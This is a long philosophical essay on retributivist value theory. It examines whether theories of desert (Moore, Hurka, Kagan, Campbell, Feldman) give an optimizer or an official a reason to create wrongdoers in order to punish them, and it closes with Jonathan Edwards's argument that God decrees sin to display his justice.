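Moore uses "the Ideal" to mean the best state of things we can conceive. Some good things seem to need evil. Compassion is directed at suffering, and a person can't hate cruelty without some idea of it. Moore calls such things *mixed goods*, meaning good wholes that contain something evil or ugly as an essential element. If that element had to actually exist, a perfect world would need some wickedness for people to hate, and an optimizer would have a reason to supply it.

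Moore replies that these goods need only the thought of an evil. Someone who watches a tragedy can pity Lear or hate Iago though neither exists. Moore allows that compassion for real suffering, when we truly believe it is real, is better as a whole than compassion for imagined suffering, but he thinks the added value never makes up for the suffering. If pity for Lear is worth 3, pity for a real old man in the same state might be worth 5, but with 10 units of real suffering the total would be −5. So a perfect world would contain tragedies in its theatres but no actual evils. For the same reason, Moore rejects the usual theological arguments that justify the evils of this world by the goods they make possible. He accepts that such an argument could work in principle but denies that we know of any case where it does.

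We can feel pity whether or not its object exists. Retributive punishment is different, because Moore describes the whole it creates as made up only of two evils, wickedness and pain, so if both are imaginary, nothing is left. When an actor playing a villain pretends to suffer, there is no wickedness or pain, and so no good from combining them. On Moore's view, a perfect world would be no worse for lacking that good, because the evils needed to produce it outweigh it.

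Moore's remarks on false belief also bear on fabricated guilt. He thinks that an attitude towards an evil we wrongly believe to be real is worse than the same attitude towards one we know to be fictional. If an official frames an innocent person so that the public can hate a criminal, that hatred is therefore worse than hatred of a villain in a play, even before we count the harm to the innocent person.

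### Whether anything limits C

Moore mostly asserts his limit on C. For punishment, his reason is that he sees no reason to think otherwise. For compassion and hatred of evil, he writes that there is "no reason to doubt" that a real evil always makes the total negative.

Any limit has to come from judgments about particular kinds of whole, because the principle of organic unities doesn't set one. The principle allows a combination to be worth far more than the sum of its parts, as Moore believes happens with the awareness of beauty.

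Moore usually makes such judgments, as Hurka describes, by imagining a universe that contains only the thing in question and asking whether it would be good. In this case, the universe would contain one cruel person in deserved pain and nothing else. Most people would probably say it would be no loss if this universe had never existed, which gives Moore some support. But that judgment is about one example, while his limit covers every degree of wickedness and every amount of pain, and an optimizer that searches through all of them needs to find only one exception.

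By Moore's own standards this is not a failure of argument, because he holds in the preface to *Principia Ethica* that no further evidence is possible for basic claims about what is good in itself. The philosopher George Sher complained that Moore's account of desert "merely restates what the retributivist has to explain". Hurka defends accounts of this kind because he thinks that attempts to derive moral views from something deeper have all failed, and that showing how the elements of a view fit together is useful. Even if he is right, the size of C remains unexplained. If we could derive the value of punishment from some other value, such as fairness, we might also be able to work out how large it was, whereas on Moore's theory we have only our sense of each case to go on.

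That sense is not very precise. Moore and his contemporaries thought people could compare values only roughly. Hurka reports that the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart doubted anyone could call one pleasure exactly twice as great as another, but was certain that turtle soup gave him more than twice as much pleasure as pea soup. Rough comparisons would be enough if C were always far below W + P. But in the example C is 12 and W + P is 16, and it seems very unlikely that anyone could reliably distinguish this by intuition from a case where C is 17.

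Ewing was more pessimistic, arguing that we can't discover the values of the parts and have no general rule for getting from them to the value of the whole. Broad agreed on both points. If they are right, the limit can't be calculated, and the numbers above show only how Moore's claims are related.

A more radical doubt is whether C exists at all. Wiegman and Dale (2024), in *The co-evolution of virtue and desert*, argue that evolution would have led people to value desert for its own sake, because creatures who did so were better at sustaining cooperation. They argue that if this explains the intuition that desert has value in itself, the intuition is poor evidence that it does. If C were zero, nobody could gain by manufacturing wrongs, but deserved punishment would also have no value apart from its effects.

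### Hurka's comparative principle

Moore thought that compassion for a pain is always less good than the pain is bad. He did not extend this to other attitudes, and he thought that admiring a beautiful thing is better than the beauty itself. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), Hurka defends a general version, the *comparative principle*, that an attitude always has less value than its object. Earlier philosophers tended to rank attitudes higher. Hastings Rashdall thought that an attitude always has *more* value than its object, and Ross gave virtue infinite value compared with all other goods.

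The difference affects whether an optimizer has reason to cause a wrong. On Rashdall's view, hating a wrong with W = 10 might be worth 11, so causing the wrong to let somebody hate it would gain 1. On Hurka's view, the hatred is worth less than 10, so causing the wrong is a loss. But this limit applies to each person's attitude separately. If twenty people hated the same wrong and each person's hatred was worth 1, the total would be 20, and causing a well-publicized wrong could produce a net gain unless something also limits the sum.

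The principle does not apply directly to C, because deserved punishment is a combination of vice and pain in one person's life, not an attitude. Hurka has argued that virtue and desert have a similar structure. In one parallel that Wiegman and Dale describe, virtue matches a positive attitude to a good or a negative attitude to an evil, and desert matches pleasure to virtue and pain to vice. But Hurka's account of moral desert in *Desert* sets no limit on C in terms of W or P. He holds that when one person is twice as vicious as another, giving the more vicious person the ideal amount of pain is twice as good as doing so for the other, and he represents this with a set of curves.

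If W and P also double, the result of creating and punishing the vice doubles too. With the numbers above, a loss of 4 becomes a loss of 8. If C were 18 instead of 12, a gain of 2 would become a gain of 4. So proportion alone doesn't remove the incentive, because if creating and punishing a small wrong produced a gain, doing the same with a large one would produce a larger gain.

A limit in the spirit of the comparative principle would work better if it required C to be less than W rather than less than P. It would then rule out manufacturing wrongs and corrupting sufferers, but still allow punishments whose pain was less bad than the good of desert. Requiring C to be less than P would be too strict on Moore's account, since punishing would then never improve matters.

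Hurka's own theory complicates this, because it includes two evils that Moore's does not. One is the evil of leaving vice unpunished. Suppose this evil is 5 and C is only 4, with W = 10 and P = 6 as before. Punishing existing vice then changes the total from −15 to −12, a gain of 3, while creating vice and punishing it lowers the total by 12. This position is much safer for a retributivist than Moore's, because most of the reason to punish comes from an evil that exists only if somebody has already done wrong, and nobody can gain by creating an evil just to remove it.

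The other evil is suffering that the person does not deserve. Hurka holds that punishing an innocent person is more bad than giving a guilty person the same punishment is good. He uses this to explain why courts should care more about sparing the innocent than about catching all the guilty. But if the theory covers whole lives, the problem of the hospital patient returns. Suppose her undeserved pain counts as an additional evil of 7. The total is −13 before anyone corrupts her and −12 afterwards, because her suffering is no longer undeserved. The optimizer gains 1 even though C is well below W. This is again an inference, this time from Hurka's premises. Blocking it would require the sum of C and the evil of undeserved suffering to be no greater than W.

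One might reply that wanting someone to become wicked is itself a vice and should count against the plan. *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka 2010) counts loving an evil for itself as a vice. But the optimizer wants the wickedness only for the sake of a whole that it believes to be better, so it could regret every unit of W and still go ahead.

### Getting W wrong

Even if Moore's limit is correct, it protects people only when the optimizer estimates W accurately. In the original example, with H at zero, C − P is 6, so creating a wrong looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks W is below 6. Suppose an optimizer considers 100 possible targets. W is really 10 for each of them, but the optimizer's estimates are spread evenly between 5 and 15, so about ten fall below 6. The optimizer corrupts those ten people because they look like the best targets, but they look best only because it has underestimated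 W for them. It expects a small gain from each and actually loses 4 each time.

Errors of this size are easy to make. Ewing argued that the state cannot use retribution as its principle of punishment because nobody can know the real degree of guilt in a criminal act. Broad thought this went too far, since we can often tell roughly how much punishment is too little or too much, and it would be "fantastic" to let every criminal go because a sentence might be slightly wrong. Broad's reply is a good one for wrongs that have already happened, because W is the same whether or not the state punishes, so an error about guilt matters only through its effect on C and on the choice of sentence. But when someone is deciding whether to create a wrong, an error about W directly affects the result.

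The optimizer can also leave out W, as the cash-box official's score does. Moore's case for punishing applies where an evil "already unavoidably exists". When a judge passes sentence, every wrong already exists, including one that the police arranged, so the judge can correctly count C − P = 6 in favour of punishing. Suppose a police inspector tempted the offender, and the inspector's superiors credit him with that 6. If nobody subtracts the 10 for the wrong, the inspector has a reason to tempt someone again, even if he, the judge and the superiors all accept Moore's limit. He may also tell himself that the offender would have done something similar sooner or later, and so treat the wrong as unavoidable, although he could have prevented it by not tempting the offender.

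According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore thought that people should follow generally useful moral rules even when they have apparently compelling evidence that breaking one would do more good, because people make so many mistakes. A rule against leading others into wrongdoing is plausibly one of these, and it would stop the inspector whatever he believed about W. But the reason to follow the rule is that our estimates are bad, so an optimizer with much better estimates would have less reason to follow it. Whether the optimizer manufactured wrongs would then depend on whether Moore was right about C.

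## Tim Campbell on creating people who deserve to suffer

Moore's limit on C applies to the total, including the wickedness and the pain. Later philosophers often set those aside and ask how good or bad it is, in terms of desert alone, that a person with a certain character has the life he has. They draw the answer as a curve. Tim Campbell (2022), in *Axiological Retributivism and the Desert Neutrality Paradox*, argues that if the curve has its usual shape, adding an evil person to the world and punishing him properly makes the world better in one respect.

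### Desert curves

Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, starts from a simpler idea, a multiplier that converts each unit of a person's well-being into value from the standpoint of desert. A blameless person's multiplier is 1, and a careless person's might be 0.8. Retributivists think some people are vicious enough to have a negative multiplier. If Dorian's is −0.3, each unit of well-being he loses makes things better by 0.3. But then Dorian can never suffer enough, so an optimizer would torture him without end.

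Kagan therefore replaces the straight line with a mountain-shaped curve. Desert value rises as Dorian's suffering approaches the amount he deserves, peaks at that amount, and falls if he suffers more.

Suppose a man deserves a life at a well-being level of −10. If x is the level he actually has, the desert value of his life could be

5 − |x + 10|

where |x + 10| is the gap between what he has and what he deserves. At −10 the value is 5, and each unit of well-being above or below that takes off 1. If he gets no punishment and lives at level 0, the value is −5. Kagan thinks the sides of the mountain should get steeper further from the peak, but straight sides make the arithmetic easier. The formula covers only desert, so its peak corresponds to C, and W, H and P have to be subtracted separately.

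Kagan leaves open how high the peaks should be. They might all be equally high, all be at zero, or be higher for people who deserve a lot of happiness or suffering. On Hurka's proportional view, doubling someone's vice doubles both the suffering he deserves and the height of the peak. Hurka holds this because he thinks that if we could inflict deserved pain on either Hitler or someone slightly vicious, inflicting it on Hitler would be better in terms of desert.

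That is plausible when both people already exist. But it means that making someone worse raises the desert value available from punishing him. For a man twice as vicious as the one above, the formula becomes 10 − |x + 20|, and full punishment is worth 10 instead of 5.

| Height of the peaks | Creating a wrongdoer and punishing him fully | Making him twice as vicious first |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | +5 | No further gain |
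| Higher for greater vice | +5 | A further +5 |
| All at zero | 0 | No further gain |

On Hurka's version, the optimizer takes a risk, because the evil of leaving vice unpunished grows with the vice. If the man escapes punishment and lives at level 0, the value is −5, or −10 if he is twice as vicious. Let q be the chance of punishing him fully. The expected value of creating him is 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5, and for the worse man it is 20q − 10. Both are positive only when q is above one half. The chance of punishment is lower than that for many ordinary crimes, but it is usually higher in a sting. Vaughan, for example, knew which house in Hoxton his burglars would be in.

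The optimizer must also be able to punish severely enough. Hurka points out that six months in jail can be good as a punishment for car theft but an evil as a punishment for murder, because it is so inadequate. If the optimizer can't push anyone below −6, punishing the less vicious man is worth 1 and punishing the worse one is worth −4, so it would do better to create petty criminals.

On Hurka's view, giving a saint the happiness she deserves is as good as giving someone as vicious as she is virtuous the pain he deserves. An optimizer that cared only about desert would therefore be as willing to create saints as wrongdoers, except when one was easier to give what they deserve. Suffering is often easier to supply than happiness, and in those cases the optimizer would prefer to create wrongdoers.

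### Adding Hitler to the world

Most discussions of retributivism, Campbell observes, compare outcomes in which the same people exist. He compares a world without Hitler to three worlds with him. To isolate desert, he supposes that the world without Hitler contains other evil deeds that are just as bad, so W and H don't differ between the outcomes. With the first formula above, the desert values are:

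| Outcome | Hitler's life | Desert value |
|---|---|---|
| A | He never exists | 0 |
| A− | A wonderful life, at +10 | −15 |
| A+ | Some of the suffering he deserves, at −5 | 0 |
| A++ | All the suffering he deserves, at −10 | +5 |

A retributivist should agree that A− is worse than A, because A− contains an evil man enjoying a life he doesn't deserve. Making that judgment means comparing Hitler's existence with his non-existence and treating non-existence as zero. By the same comparison, A++ is better than A. If the peak is above zero, adding a perfectly punished evil person must improve the outcome as far as desert goes.

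Campbell finds this "unpalatably sadistic". He imagines a world in which Hitler has already had all the suffering he deserves, and a machine that can copy Hitler as he was near the end of his life. The copy would be as evil as the original, would wholeheartedly endorse what he did, and would have done the same in his place. Someone could make the copy and then give it exactly the suffering it deserves. Campbell thinks this would not make the world better in any respect.

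The copy hasn't committed Hitler's crimes, though Campbell thinks it might still deserve some punishment for its character. Hurka would say it deserves no *legal* punishment, since vicious feelings without any intention to act don't merit any. Campbell avoids this difficulty in a later version by having the copy repeat some of the crimes. Whether someone made to order can be guilty at all is a separate question. In an appendix, Campbell shows that the problem doesn't depend on measuring well-being over a whole life, since it also arises if an evil person deserves only a bad period in a life that is good overall.

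Campbell warns readers to judge outcomes without imagining that they are choosing between them, because choosing can distort their intuitions, but the machine example makes it easy for them to imagine exactly that. They may be reacting to the person who would switch the machine on, or to the total value of the outcome. If the copy's wickedness and its suffering are each an evil of 10, creating and punishing it changes the total by 5 − 20, or −15. An improvement of 5 would be hard to notice within a loss of 15. So someone who accepts Moore's limit can admit that A++ is better than A in one respect and still never want to make the copy.

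In a case Campbell describes, the copy harms innocent people, but its makers help other innocent people by the same amount, so the innocent are equally well off overall with or without it. Desert could then decide the matter, and a consequentialist retributivist may have to say that we are morally required to create the copy and punish it.

This works only if the makers have no better option, such as helping those people without creating the copy, and Campbell assumes they have none. The copy's wickedness and pain also count against creating it, so the two outcomes are tied only if someone ignores W and P. I think the argument is most damaging to theories on which C is very large or W is missing. Defenders of other theories need a reason to believe that C stays below W + P, and Moore gave very little reason to.

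### Three ways to make the addition neutral

Many retributivists would prefer to say that adding a perfectly punished evil person makes the world neither better nor worse. Campbell thinks they should want to say this, because nothing in retributivism suggests that adding such a person makes the world worse in terms of desert. The philosopher Jan Narveson took a similar view of happiness: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." John Broome argued that this kind of neutrality does not fit into a consistent ranking of outcomes, and Campbell adapts Broome's arguments to desert.

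The simplest way to be neutral is to say that the worlds are *equally good*. A+ and A++ would then each be exactly as good as A, and so exactly as good as each other. A retributivist has to deny that A+ and A++ are equally good, because Hitler gets all the suffering he deserves in A++ and only some of it in A+.

A retributivist can instead say that the worlds are *incommensurate*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Some people think this about Mozart and Debussy as composers. Calling the worlds incommensurate avoids the contradiction, because two things can each be incommensurate with a third even when one of them is better than the other. For example, a slightly better Debussy might still be incommensurate with Mozart.

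Campbell objects that this is ad hoc. Mozart and Debussy are hard to compare because each is better in some ways, whereas adding Hitler involves no such trade-off. He also argues that it gives the wrong result when there is a second wrongdoer. In the four worlds below, the numbers are desert values. Stalin's is 5 when he gets all the suffering he deserves and 3 when he gets slightly less.

| World | Stalin | Hitler |
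|---|---|---|
| J | 5 | Never exists |
| K | 5 | 0 |
| L | 3 | 5 |
| M | 3 | Never exists |

On this proposal, adding Hitler is neutral at either level, so K is incommensurate with J, and L with M. L is better than K, because Hitler's gain of 5 outweighs Stalin's loss of 2. The difficulty comes in comparing L with J:

- If L were worse than J, then K, which is worse than L, would also be worse than J. But K and J are incommensurate.
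- If L were better than J or equally good, then L would be better than M, because J is better than M. But L and M are incommensurate.

So L and J must be incommensurate too. But L differs from J in only two ways. In L, Stalin gets less than he deserves, which is bad, and Hitler also exists, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change combined with a neutral one ought to make things worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it prevents the loss from making L worse than J.

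An optimizer that must never choose an outcome worse than an available alternative could exploit this. It can't just let Stalin off lightly, because M is worse than J. But if it also creates Hitler and punishes him fully, the result is L, which is not worse than J. Creating wrongdoers would no longer count as an improvement, but it would permit failures that the rule otherwise forbids.

The remaining option is *conditional goodness*. If an evil person exists, it is good that he suffers as he deserves, but this is no reason for him to exist. This seems closest to what most retributivists believe, and Campbell agrees that it isn't ad hoc. But it also leads to a contradiction. L and M differ only in whether Hitler exists, so they should be equally good. K is better than M, because Stalin's punishment is closer to what he deserves and Hitler's existence is neutral. L is better than K, as before.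 So L is better than M, which contradicts the claim that they are equally good.

The last step assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if L is better than K and K is better than M, then L is better than M. Campbell mentions that the philosopher Larry Temkin has explored rejecting transitivity, but the rankings can then be circular. In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) finds such a circle in a theory that compares only the welfare of people who exist in both outcomes.

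A circle for desert is easy to construct. Ann and Ben exist in the first world, where Ann gets full punishment and Ben gets too little. Ben and Cal exist in the second, where Ben gets full punishment and Cal gets too little. Cal and Ann exist in the third, where Cal gets full punishment and Ann gets too little. If we compare two worlds only by what happens to the person who exists in both, the second is better than the first, the third is better than the second, and the first is better than the third. Someone choosing among the three would do wrong whatever they chose, because each world is worse than another available one.

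### Feldman's desert-adjusted utilitarianism

A positive peak has larger consequences when an optimizer can create any number of people. In the 1990s, the philosopher Fred Feldman proposed *justicism*, a desert-adjusted version of utilitarianism. In *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, he addresses Derek Parfit's question of how many people there should ever be. If only total happiness matters, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

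Feldman's answer is to adjust the value of each person's pleasure and pain for what that person deserves, then add up the results. Arrhenius reports in *Desert as Fit* that Feldman assigns a value of 200 to the life of a person who deserves and receives 100 units of pleasure, but −49 to the life of one who deserves 100 and receives only 1. A huge population of people who deserve 100 and receive only 1 therefore has a very large negative value.

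Arrhenius (2003), in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics*, concludes that it is unclear whether justicism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and that it is not convincing as an account of which populations are better. One difficulty is that people might deserve much less than 100 units. Feldman puts the value of a life that deserves and receives one unit at 2, so a billion billion such lives are worth two billion billion, far more than the two trillion for ten billion people who deserve and receive 100.

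For wrongdoers, the result depends on how justicism treats deserved pain. Feldman holds that pain is less bad when somebody deserves it, and he considers the stronger views that deserved pain isn't bad at all or is even good. If it were good, and each punished wrongdoer added just 1 to the total, three trillion punished wrongdoers would be better than ten billion people enjoying all the happiness they deserved. Moore could object that each wrongdoer's wickedness also counts against the total. Feldman can't say this, at least in the hedonist version of justicism, because that version counts only pleasures and pains.

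Arrhenius's thesis also tests justicism against what he calls the Non-Sadism Condition, which is roughly that adding people with bad lives should never be better than adding people with good ones. Feldman's values violate this condition even if deserved pain is neutral. A wrongdoer in deserved pain would then add 0, while a person who deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets 1 would add −49, although her life is still worth living. An optimizer that had to create someone and had little happiness to give would choose the wrongdoer.

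In *Desert as Fit*, Arrhenius tries to rescue part of the theory as an account of fair distribution. He gives each life a value for its pleasure or pain and adds a separate value for how well this fits what the person deserves. A closer fit is better, and an improvement matters more when the fit is poor. These principles apply only to comparisons between lives with the same level of desert, so they would still hold if we raised or lowered the fit value of every life by 5. They are sensible guides to sharing happiness among existing people, but they don't determine the peak fit value, which a life has when the person gets exactly what they deserve. Whether adding a punished wrongdoer is an improvement depends on that value.

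### A peak at zero

Subtracting 5 from the original formula gives

−|x + 10|

so that the peak is at zero. Kagan calls this the "sea level" version, because the mountains are all underwater and their peaks just touch the surface. Deserved punishment then removes a defect without adding anything good. Campbell suggests it as a fallback for people who give up retributivism but still think desert matters.

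In Campbell's example, A++ now has a value of 0, the same as A, while A+ falls to −5 and A− to −20. No number of added wrongdoers, however vicious, can contribute more than zero to desert. W, H and P still count against the scheme, so creating a wrongdoer in order to punish him changes the total by −(W + H + P) at best, which is never a gain.

This protects people better than Moore's limit, which fails when an optimizer underestimates W. With the peak at zero, even an optimizer that ignored W would expect to gain nothing.

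The reasons for punishing existing wrongdoers stay the same. With the original formula, moving the man from level 0 to −10 raised desert value from −5 to 5. With the revised formula, the same move raises it from −10 to 0, also a gain of 10. Lowering the whole curve by a fixed amount doesn't affect any comparison between outcomes in which the same people exist and deserve the same things.

For this reason, we can't use intuitions about existing wrongdoers to determine how high the peak is. Campbell introduces retributivism with an example of Temkin's, in which Hitler catches a cold in a blissful afterlife. Temkin's reaction is "Hooray for the cold!" If the cold lowers Hitler's well-being from 10 to 9, desert value rises from −15 to −14 under the original formula and from −20 to −19 under the new one. People who share Temkin's reaction can therefore accept either formula.

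A retributivist who accepts a zero peak must give up the claim that deserved suffering is good. Michael Moore, for example, could no longer say that it is intrinsically good for the guilty to receive their just deserts, only that it is bad when they don't. Campbell calls the positive claim the most central commitment of the view he is criticizing, but retributivists who base punishment on duty do not need it.

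Applying the formula to everyone creates another problem. A good person who got exactly the happiness she deserved would add nothing in terms of desert, one who got slightly less would make things worse than if she had never lived, and an empty world would be perfectly just. A retributivist could avoid this by putting the peak at zero only for people who deserve to suffer and keeping it positive for people who deserve to be happy. This would abandon Hurka's symmetry between virtue and vice, but the symmetry seems less important than removing a reason to create wrongdoers.

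*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* puts the peak for vicious people below zero, and lower still for more vicious people, because a world with no value seems better than a world containing only people who deserve to suffer. On this view, making someone a worse person always lowers the best value available. But the curve measures both the value of the person's well-being and its justice, so its height is closer to C − P than to C. A peak below zero is therefore compatible with a positive C, as long as C is smaller than P.

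A zero peak doesn't remove the gain from corrupting people who already suffer, such as the jailer's innocent prisoner. If the prisoner lives at −10 and the jailer corrupts him until he deserves −10, his desert value rises from −10 to 0, so W would have to be at least 10 to prevent a gain.

Leaving the original wrong out of the count also still produces a gain. Suppose an official tempts an honest man into a wrong for which the man deserves −10. Desert value falls from 0 to −10 and returns to 0 when the man is punished, but superiors who start counting after the wrong will credit the official with 10.

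## Jonathan Edwards on why God decrees sin

The official in the last example gains only because his superiors assess what happens after the wrong and leave out the wrong itself. An all-powerful creator can't leave it out, because every wrong follows from what he chose to create. Any good he gets from punishment therefore has to outweigh the sin as well. Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758), a New England minister and philosopher, argued that showing God's justice is good enough to do so.

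Edwards, a Calvinist, held that God decided from eternity everything that would happen, including whom he would save (the *elect*) and whom he would send to hell (the *reprobate*). Calvinists call these decisions God's *decrees*. Their opponents, the Arminians, held that God foresees people's free choices but doesn't determine them.

### The argument from complete glory

Edwards kept private notebooks, the *Miscellanies*, and editors later gathered his entries on this subject as *Concerning the Divine Decrees in General, and Election In Particular*. Entry 348 argues roughly as follows:

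1. It is good for God's infinite glory to shine out.
2. For the same reason, all of it should shine out, each part in proportion to its real greatness. Otherwise those who see it get a false idea of God.
3. God's glory includes his majesty, his justice and his hatred of sin, as well as his love.
4. Nobody could see these parts properly unless God had decreed sin and punishment.
5. So it is right for God to decree them.

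Edwards defends the first step in *A Dissertation Concerning the End for Which God Created the World*, where he says it is desirable in itself that other beings should know God's perfections and see them at work.

In entry 348, Edwards also argues that evil serves the good of creatures. Their happiness consists in knowing God and sensing his love, but "the sense of good is comparatively dull and flat, without the knowledge of evil". If there were no sin to pardon and no misery to escape, God could not show mercy, and people would prize his goodness less.

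The biblical source is Romans 9. After saying that God chose Jacob over his twin Esau before either had done anything, Paul asks in verses 22–23: what if God, wanting to show his wrath and power, put up with people heading for destruction, to make his glory known to those who would receive mercy? The Christian website Desiring God takes this to mean that God made the universe to display all his perfections, including wrath. The passage is less definite than this reading, because Paul phrases it as a "what if". Hart (2019), in *Theological Determinism and the Goodness of God*, suggests that Christians should treat it as an explanation that may be true for all we know.

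The good in this argument isn't C, the fit between a wrong and its punishment. It lies in somebody's seeing God's justice in the punishment. If D is the value of that display, creating a wrong and punishing it pays when

C + D > W + H + P

Campbell's fallback, a peak at zero, therefore doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose deserved punishment adds nothing good in itself, so C = 0, and let H = 0, W = 10 and P = 6. Creating a sinner and punishing him would then lower the total by 16. But if twenty people watch and each gains 1 from understanding justice better, D is 20 and the total rises by 4 instead. A bigger audience increases D without increasing W or P.

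### Edwards's sum

Edwards accepts this kind of test. In entry 704 he writes that God must will an evil if "the sum total of good with the evil is more than without it", and more than in any other case. He imagines a prince with perfect foresight who sees that an act of treason would greatly benefit his kingdom. Edwards thinks the prince would be wise to let the traitor go ahead, and could still hate the treason and enforce the death penalty for it.

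Edwards's *Freedom of the Will* (1754, modernised by Jonathan Bennett in 2006) says that ordinary people may not arrange for sin to happen for the sake of some good, because they can't see far enough ahead to know that the good will come of it, and because they don't own or govern the universe. The first reason, like Moore's case for following moral rules, doesn't apply to an agent that makes no mistakes, but the second would still apply to a human official with perfect foresight.

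Moore knew of no actual case in which an evil was worth the good it made possible. Edwards doesn't calculate whether sin is such a case, and his other beliefs make that hard to do. In his sermon *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*, he calls sin infinitely evil and its punishment eternal. W and P are then both infinite, so D would have to be infinite too, and subtracting one infinite quantity from another gives no definite answer. In effect, he reasons backwards from the fact that sin exists to the conclusion that the best course of events must include it, because God controls everything and always chooses the best. The official with the cash box can't argue this way, since nothing guarantees that whatever he arranges is for the best.

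### Which decree comes first

Calvinists disagreed about the logical (not temporal) order of God's eternal decrees. *Supralapsarians* put the choice of whom to save and whom to condemn before the decree of the Fall, the first human sin. *Infralapsarians* put it after, so that God chooses among people he already regards as fallen.

On the infralapsarian order, God decrees W before deciding to punish, although the decree of the Fall still needs its own reason. The supralapsarian order is much closer to the cash-box scheme, because God decides to condemn certain people and then decrees the sin that will make them deserve it.

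Edwards was a supralapsarian about salvation only. He argues that God's decision to love a certain number of people and make them happy comes first because it presupposes nothing about them, not even that they exist. But punishment presupposes a sin. For example, the biblical king Adonibezek cut off the thumbs and big toes of seventy other kings and later lost his own. God must have had that cruelty in view before decreeing a punishment to match it. Edwards complains that other theologians treated punitive justice as an end in itself, when it is only a means of showing God's holiness and greatness.

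This means that God doesn't pick out anyone for hell before considering him as a sinner, but God still has a reason for there to be sinners. His decision to glorify his holiness and greatness comes before the Fall, and according to entry 348 he can't fully glorify them without sin and punishment. Similarly, an official who needs a certain number of convictions has a reason to leave cash boxes lying around even if he hasn't yet picked out any particular clerk, and even if he wants the convictions only as a means to something else.

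Hart, whose supervisors were the Hill and McLeod of the entrapment papers, defends a fully supralapsarian order of God's decrees. God first loves certain possible people, the elect, and decides to create them. He then decides to create others, whom he does not love as a father, so that their punishment can teach the elect about God. This is the opposite end of the scale from standing by while others do wrong, because God creates the wrongdoers in order to punish them.

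### Showing justice without sinners

Calvinists can't explain hell as something God must allow for people to be free, because they think God could have led everyone to choose him freely. Irby (2023), in *A Calvinistic Divine Glory Defense*, argues that they can appeal instead to God's pursuit of his own glory. Critics object that glory doesn't require hell. Rauser (2011), in *The Great Implausibility of Calvinistic Damnation Part 1*, says the crucial premise is that God's fullest glory involves saving some people and condemning others. In a sequel, *Is God the Ultimate Utilitarian*, he calls this premise extraordinarily implausible at first sight.

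Harris (2025), in *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism*, argues that any good that might justify hell must be at least as great as the suffering, and that God must be unable to prevent the suffering without losing that good or allowing something just as bad. Harris argues that justice fails the second test. Christians believe that God gives some people better than they deserve without being unjust, so he could do the same for everyone. This is a good reply to the claim that justice requires hell, but Edwards can grant that God would still be just if he pardoned everyone and object that nobody would then see his punitive justice.

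The theologian Oliver Crisp objected that Christians already have a display of God's justice in the death of Christ, who they believe bore the punishment for other people's sins, so God could have saved everyone. But Crisp later noticed, in a passage Hart quotes, that Christ was innocent, so his suffering doesn't show anyone getting what they deserve. Hart adds that the suffering was brief and doesn't show which punishments fit greed, pride or lust.

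The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives Christ's death a different role. According to the blog White Rose Review (2021), he counts God's becoming human and atoning for sin among the greatest goods a world can contain. On that view, the best worlds must include sinners, but it isn't obvious that anyone has to be in hell.

God could also show people what hell would be like without sending anyone there. Hart replies that seeing a strong man really lift a truck is better than watching a convincing film of it, and that awe at something unreal is misplaced. Moore had granted much the same about pity for real suffering. But Hart needs seeing the real thing to be enough of an improvement to justify an inhabited hell, and his example doesn't show this because nobody gets hurt when the man lifts the truck.

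Some of Hart's goods do require many real victims. He suggests that a banquet guest is more grateful for the invitation on learning that a crowd outside couldn't get one, and that the elect will likewise be more grateful if God saves only a few. This makes the incentive worse, because each additional reprobate makes everyone in heaven more grateful.

Hart concedes that such goods are smaller than the evil of hell if we weigh them impartially, so they could not justify hell on an agent-neutral sum like Edwards's. He appeals instead to partiality. Suppose a genie will drop two cages into lava, one holding a member of your family and the other five strangers, but lets you save one cage. Many people think you may save your relative. Hart argues that if only the elect are God's children, God may likewise give their good more weight than the misery of the reprobate.

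In the genie case, the genie has already put everyone in danger, and you are choosing whom to rescue. Hart's God, by contrast, creates the strangers and puts them over the lava so that his children will appreciate being safe. Most people who accept partiality would not let a parent do that. Hart claims only that nobody can prove these goods are insufficient, a modest standard for so large a harm. His argument also shows that an agent-relative concern can create an incentive to manufacture wrongdoers where an agent-neutral sum would not.

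Hart's version avoids a problem raised by Beilby (2004), who argues in *Divine Aseity, Divine Freedom* that if God's basic purpose is to demonstrate his glory, he needs somebody to demonstrate it to, although Calvinists say he depends on nothing. In Hart's account, the display benefits the elect, so God doesn't need it for himself.

### Permitting sin and causing it

The Arminians objected that Calvinism makes God the author of sin. In *Freedom of the Will*, Edwards replies that God is not the author of sin if the phrase means the one who commits it. He dislikes the phrase, but accepts that it applies to God if it means one who could prevent the sin, doesn't, and arranges things so that it will certainly follow. He compares God to the sun, which produces light by its presence, whereas darkness follows only when it sets, so the darkness is no evidence that the sun itself is dark.

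The comparison supports the claim that God is not himself wicked, but does less to show that he isn't responsible for sin. A man who switches off the only light on a staircase, knowing his neighbour will fall, has also produced darkness only by taking something away, and we would blame him for the fall.

Letting something happen usually differs from causing it because it would have happened without you. John Francis had his own pistol and his own reasons, and would have attacked Queen Victoria even if Prince Albert had never been born. If God determines everything, no sin is independent of him in this way. Edwards insists on this when he argues against the Arminians. He says a person's nature is "altogether the fruit of [God's] mere will", and that God could have chosen not to create those who would reject him. God could also have given everyone motives strong enough to keep them obedient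 without taking away their freedom, as he does for the angels in heaven. Edwards even argues that permitting something for the sake of the good it will bring is the same as willing it.

The distinction now rests only on the claim that God brings sin about by withholding help, without putting any evil into the sinner. Even that is difficult to maintain, because Edwards also thought that God is the only real cause of physical and mental events, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jonathan Edwards* (2002). A sinful choice is a mental event, so God would seem to cause it as directly as any other.

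Edwards makes a fairer point when he says that the Arminians share the problem, since their God also foresees every sin and creates the world anyway. But an Arminian can say that God could not have created free people without accepting some of their sins, and Edwards has ruled that answer out for himself.

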